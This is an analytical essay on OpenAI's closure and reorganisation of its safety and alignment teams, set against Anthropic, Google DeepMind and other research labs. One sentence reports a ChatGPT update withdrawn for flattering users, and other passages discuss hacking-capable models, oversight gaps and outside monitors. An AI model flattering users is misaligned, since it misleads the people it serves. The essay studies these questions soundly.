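| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI moved all seven staff to other teams |
| Safety Systems | Still exists | Building safeguards and testing models | Since July 2026 it has reported to the vice president of research and safety |
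| Preparedness | From 2023 | Assessing catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported its closure, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI's Superalignment team had the most ambitious start. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI gave them four years to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI and promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

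That promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power as of July 2023 and no share of later growth. If the total tripled every year, the promised amount would be under 7 per cent of it after one year, about 2 per cent after two and less than 1 per cent after three. OpenAI also planned to spread the computing over four years, so a low figure in the first year would not in itself have broken the promise. Nobody outside OpenAI could check, because it never published the total.

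About half a dozen people who knew the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn in May 2024 that OpenAI had broken its promise. They said the team had never come near the promised 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for processors. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's complaint about the company's priorities. Leike also wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it.

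Others followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, about 16 remained by August. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout.

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which worked more on policy than on training methods. OpenAI closed the team when he resigned in October 2024, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economic research went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. One of them, Rosie Campbell, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, members of the closed teams could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell left because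 she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do.

Mission Alignment is a doubtful example of an alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a company description closer to alignment research, about keeping systems "consistently aligned with human values". The team had only seven people. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and left the company five months later.

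The changes of 2026 affected many more people. In the spring, Altman handed his oversight of safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In July, Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left. Zeff, who broke the story in Wired, quotes Chen's explanation that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

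### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research job the next year. His successor had stepped down by April 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who led the internal Safety Advisory Group, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". A former employee told the newsletter that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

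In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned the team's subjects to senior staff in existing teams. The company called the wider restructuring "streamlining" ahead of its stock market listing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, noted that nobody seemed to have lost a job, but no single team now had a view of all the risks.

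OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its earlier story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), reporting that the only change was the removal of Dylan Scandinaro as head of Preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's response.

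Both sides agree that specialists in each subject still do the work and that Scandinaro no longer leads them. They disagree about whether those specialists are still a team. That matters less than whether someone has the time and authority to combine their findings. For example, a model might be fairly good at hacking and fairly good at improving its own code, but not alarmingly good at either. Two specialists could each approve it, and only someone looking at both results would ask what it could do with the two skills together. OpenAI says Jain fills that role. She also runs the rest of safety, so she has less time for it than a head of Preparedness would.

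### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI and began leading similar research there on supervising systems that are hard for people to check. So some of the long-term alignment work that OpenAI had stopped supporting moved to a competitor. John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's alignment work after Leike, followed him to Anthropic in August 2024 and later left.

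Anthropic's research pages list alignment and interpretability as separate teams, alongside groups that study dangerous abilities and the effects of AI on society. The alignment team's stated job includes keeping future models helpful, honest and harmless. The interpretability team, led by co-founder Chris Olah, has published since 2021, the year the company was founded. Anthropic has lost safety staff as well, including the head of its safeguards research team, who resigned in February 2026 with a public warning about the state of the world. But it has not closed either of its two main alignment groups.

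Google DeepMind has had researchers working on AGI safety since before OpenAI released its first large language model. In August 2024, the leaders of its AGI safety and alignment team wrote that the team had grown by 39 per cent the year before and by another 37 per cent so far that year. It had therefore nearly doubled in about twenty months, a period that includes the entire time Superalignment existed. The team belongs to a larger safety organisation that also trains the current Gemini models to behave safely. This arrangement is somewhere between insulation and absorption, because the long-horizon researchers have their own team but share a boss with people who work on the product.

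Neither company regularly publishes the size of these teams, and companies are more likely to announce a new team on their websites than the end of an old one. Still, former employees and journalists would probably have noticed if either company had closed its main alignment team.

The impression that frontier AI companies are closing such teams therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Microsoft laid off an ethics team in early 2023, and later that year Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to generative AI products. Those groups mainly studied harms from existing products, so their closure is weak evidence about alignment research teams.

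OpenAI's record also depends on whom one counts. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, said at the Musk trial that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a collection of reports from The Verge. He said other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done. His 200 include people who build safeguards, run tests, investigate misuse and write the rules for how models should behave, whereas Kokotajlo's 16 were people concerned with AGI. Safety work tied to products could have grown while the group focused on AGI shrank. Nobody has repeated Kokotajlo's count since August 2024, so we can't tell whether that group has recovered.

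### What happened to research unrelated to safety

If AI companies had treated safety teams unusually badly, other exploratory groups should have done better. Several did no better.

Google Brain, founded in 2011, was one of the most successful research groups in AI, and its members helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged it with DeepMind. The combined group was soon responsible for building Gemini. Brain's staff gained computing power and a central place in the company, but the group lost its name and much of its freedom to follow its own interests.

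FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, did worse. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs across its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new group it had hired at great expense to build its next models. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR in 2013, left soon after to start his own company.

OpenAI also cut back on research outside safety. The teams behind the Sora video generator and the DALL-E image generator ran short of resources, and the company wound down several projects unrelated to language, according to Dataconomy, which relays the Financial Times. A source in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* said that life outside the central teams had become "increasingly political". In OpenAI's defence, Chen said that putting research into use speeds up learning. OpenAI later closed the Sora app.

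OpenAI's Model Behavior team lost its independence even though its work mattered to customers. The team of about 14 people shaped how ChatGPT talks to its users. TechCrunch reported that Chen moved them into the much larger post-training team in August 2025. Only a few months earlier, the company had withdrawn an update because it flattered users, which showed why the team's work was important. When work is useful to a product, it is more likely to continue, but the group doing it is also easier to absorb because the product team already has a place for it.

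Senior departures were also common outside safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that within about a month in the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost its second-in-command, its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer, and its heads of safety and ethics. One source described the changes as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders. Because executives in other areas left at about the same time, the head of safety's departure is weak evidence that OpenAI was hostile to safety.

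These cases suggest that the cause mostly applies to AI company research in general. When a competitor pulls ahead or a stock market listing approaches, executives move people and processors to the main model. Brain's researchers could keep doing what they were good at inside Gemini, because they already worked on building better models. But a researcher who studies systems that don't exist yet has to change subject to contribute to the main model. The comparison is rough, because Brain and FAIR are famous, and lesser-known groups may have kept their independence without attracting notice.

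### Independent judgement or real influence

Critics think a safety team loses its independent judgement when it is absorbed into the research organisation. Suppose the safety staff want three more weeks to test a model that research has just finished. If safety and research have separate leaders, the two can take the disagreement to someone senior to both. A vice president who runs both decides alone and will miss research targets if the tests go ahead, and more senior executives may never learn that there was a disagreement.

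Chen takes the opposite view. He told Wired that integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate team that sees a model two weeks before release can do little except object, whereas people involved from the start can change the training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is evidence for his view, since the method spread through OpenAI once some of the people who developed it worked on products. Glaese was also head of alignment before taking the job, so in one sense the company put an alignment researcher in charge of research.

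Whether a safety team benefits from working closely with model developers depends on the kind of work it does. Closeness helps people developing a training method, because they need access to the model and cooperative colleagues, but it hurts those judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, because they need to be able to say no to those colleagues. By this reasoning, absorbing Superalignment could have helped some of its research reach the models, while absorbing Preparedness would do more harm. Long-horizon alignment work gains least from closeness because it can't be applied to any current model.

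Formal separation doesn't guarantee independence either, and a separate safety board is of little use if the chief executive can bypass it. OpenAI had an internal safety board to review new models. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes sworn testimony by Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, that chief executive Sam Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that board's review.

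The months after the merger provide some evidence for each side. In August OpenAI restricted Astra over its possible hacking abilities, even though this disrupted the company's own research, so someone's warning still influenced what the company did.

In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. OpenAI gave no details, so outsiders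 can't judge who is right. The three also said that how the company had talked about their dismissals was making colleagues afraid to disagree openly. If so, the company's statements have harmed independent judgement, whatever the reason for the firings.

The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. Five weeks later, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside OpenAI to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can't reassign METR's staff to a product, so this arrangement could restore some of the independence that safety teams lose when they are absorbed into other teams. Whether it does depends on what the assessors may examine, and OpenAI had excluded its managers'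 conduct from the Hugging Face investigation. Outside assessors also don't replace a team that spends years developing new methods.

### The board crisis and other causes

A conflict between Altman and Sutskever, one of Superalignment's two leaders, could explain the team's end without any appeal to economics. Sutskever had helped the board dismiss Altman in November 2023. Fortune (2026) reports his testimony that he wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", then signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he feared for the company's survival. After Altman returned, Sutskever's team depended on the chief executive he had tried to remove for its computing power. In the economists' account, none of the old labs declined because of a conflict like this.

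The crisis probably explains much about when the team ended. It explains less about why Leike left, since he had no seat on the board and said he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. It explains even less about the later teams. Altman announced Mission Alignment himself, ten months after his return, and OpenAI closed it 27 months after the crisis. The crisis may still have had an indirect effect through the new board. Campbell testified that its members lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced.

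Most of the closures also came as a leader was resigning or changing jobs. A small team often depends on one person to argue for its budget. When that person leaves, the company may find it simpler to move the staff to other teams than to hire a successor. This could happen to a team in any field. But leaders also resign because they are losing the argument over the budget, as Leike seems to have done, so the departure may be a result of the team's decline rather than its cause.

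Lawfare makes a stronger claim about such departures. It argues that if people who think AI could be catastrophic give up one of the best positions for preventing that, they must have concluded that the company had abandoned its commitment to safety. That follows only if they had nowhere better to go. Leike could do much the same research at Anthropic, with a more sympathetic employer, so he could reasonably have left even if OpenAI had only become a somewhat worse place for it. Resignations are more informative when people give up the research altogether.

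### How far the record fits the forecasts

The second forecast, that companies absorb or close separate groups, fits OpenAI well, but so far not Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The first forecast, that money moves to work that products use, fits the end of Superalignment and the move of Brain's researchers to Gemini. Without figures for spending on long-horizon work, though, nobody can say whether it describes OpenAI's safety budget as a whole.

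The fifth forecast, slow decline after a loss of market power or pressure from investors, does not hold at OpenAI. The company closed its Superalignment team within a year of creating it, while revenue was growing fast and investors were eager to buy its shares. The changes of 2026 fit somewhat better, because a stock market listing was approaching and Anthropic was a strong competitor, but they also took only months.

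These teams' histories provide little evidence about the other two forecasts. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish, but he worked on policy, and rivals could hardly have used that research to win customers. The Superalignment team didn't last long enough to show whether OpenAI would have ignored its results.

This evidence comes from very few cases. OpenAI's closures are closer to one piece of evidence than several, because one chief executive and a small group of managers made all of those decisions. Of the three companies, one has closed its main separate alignment team. If the three were a random sample of such companies, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of closure would run from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent. Even that range overstates what we know, because the cases aren't independent, as Anthropic's alignment team is stronger partly because OpenAI's broke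 up.
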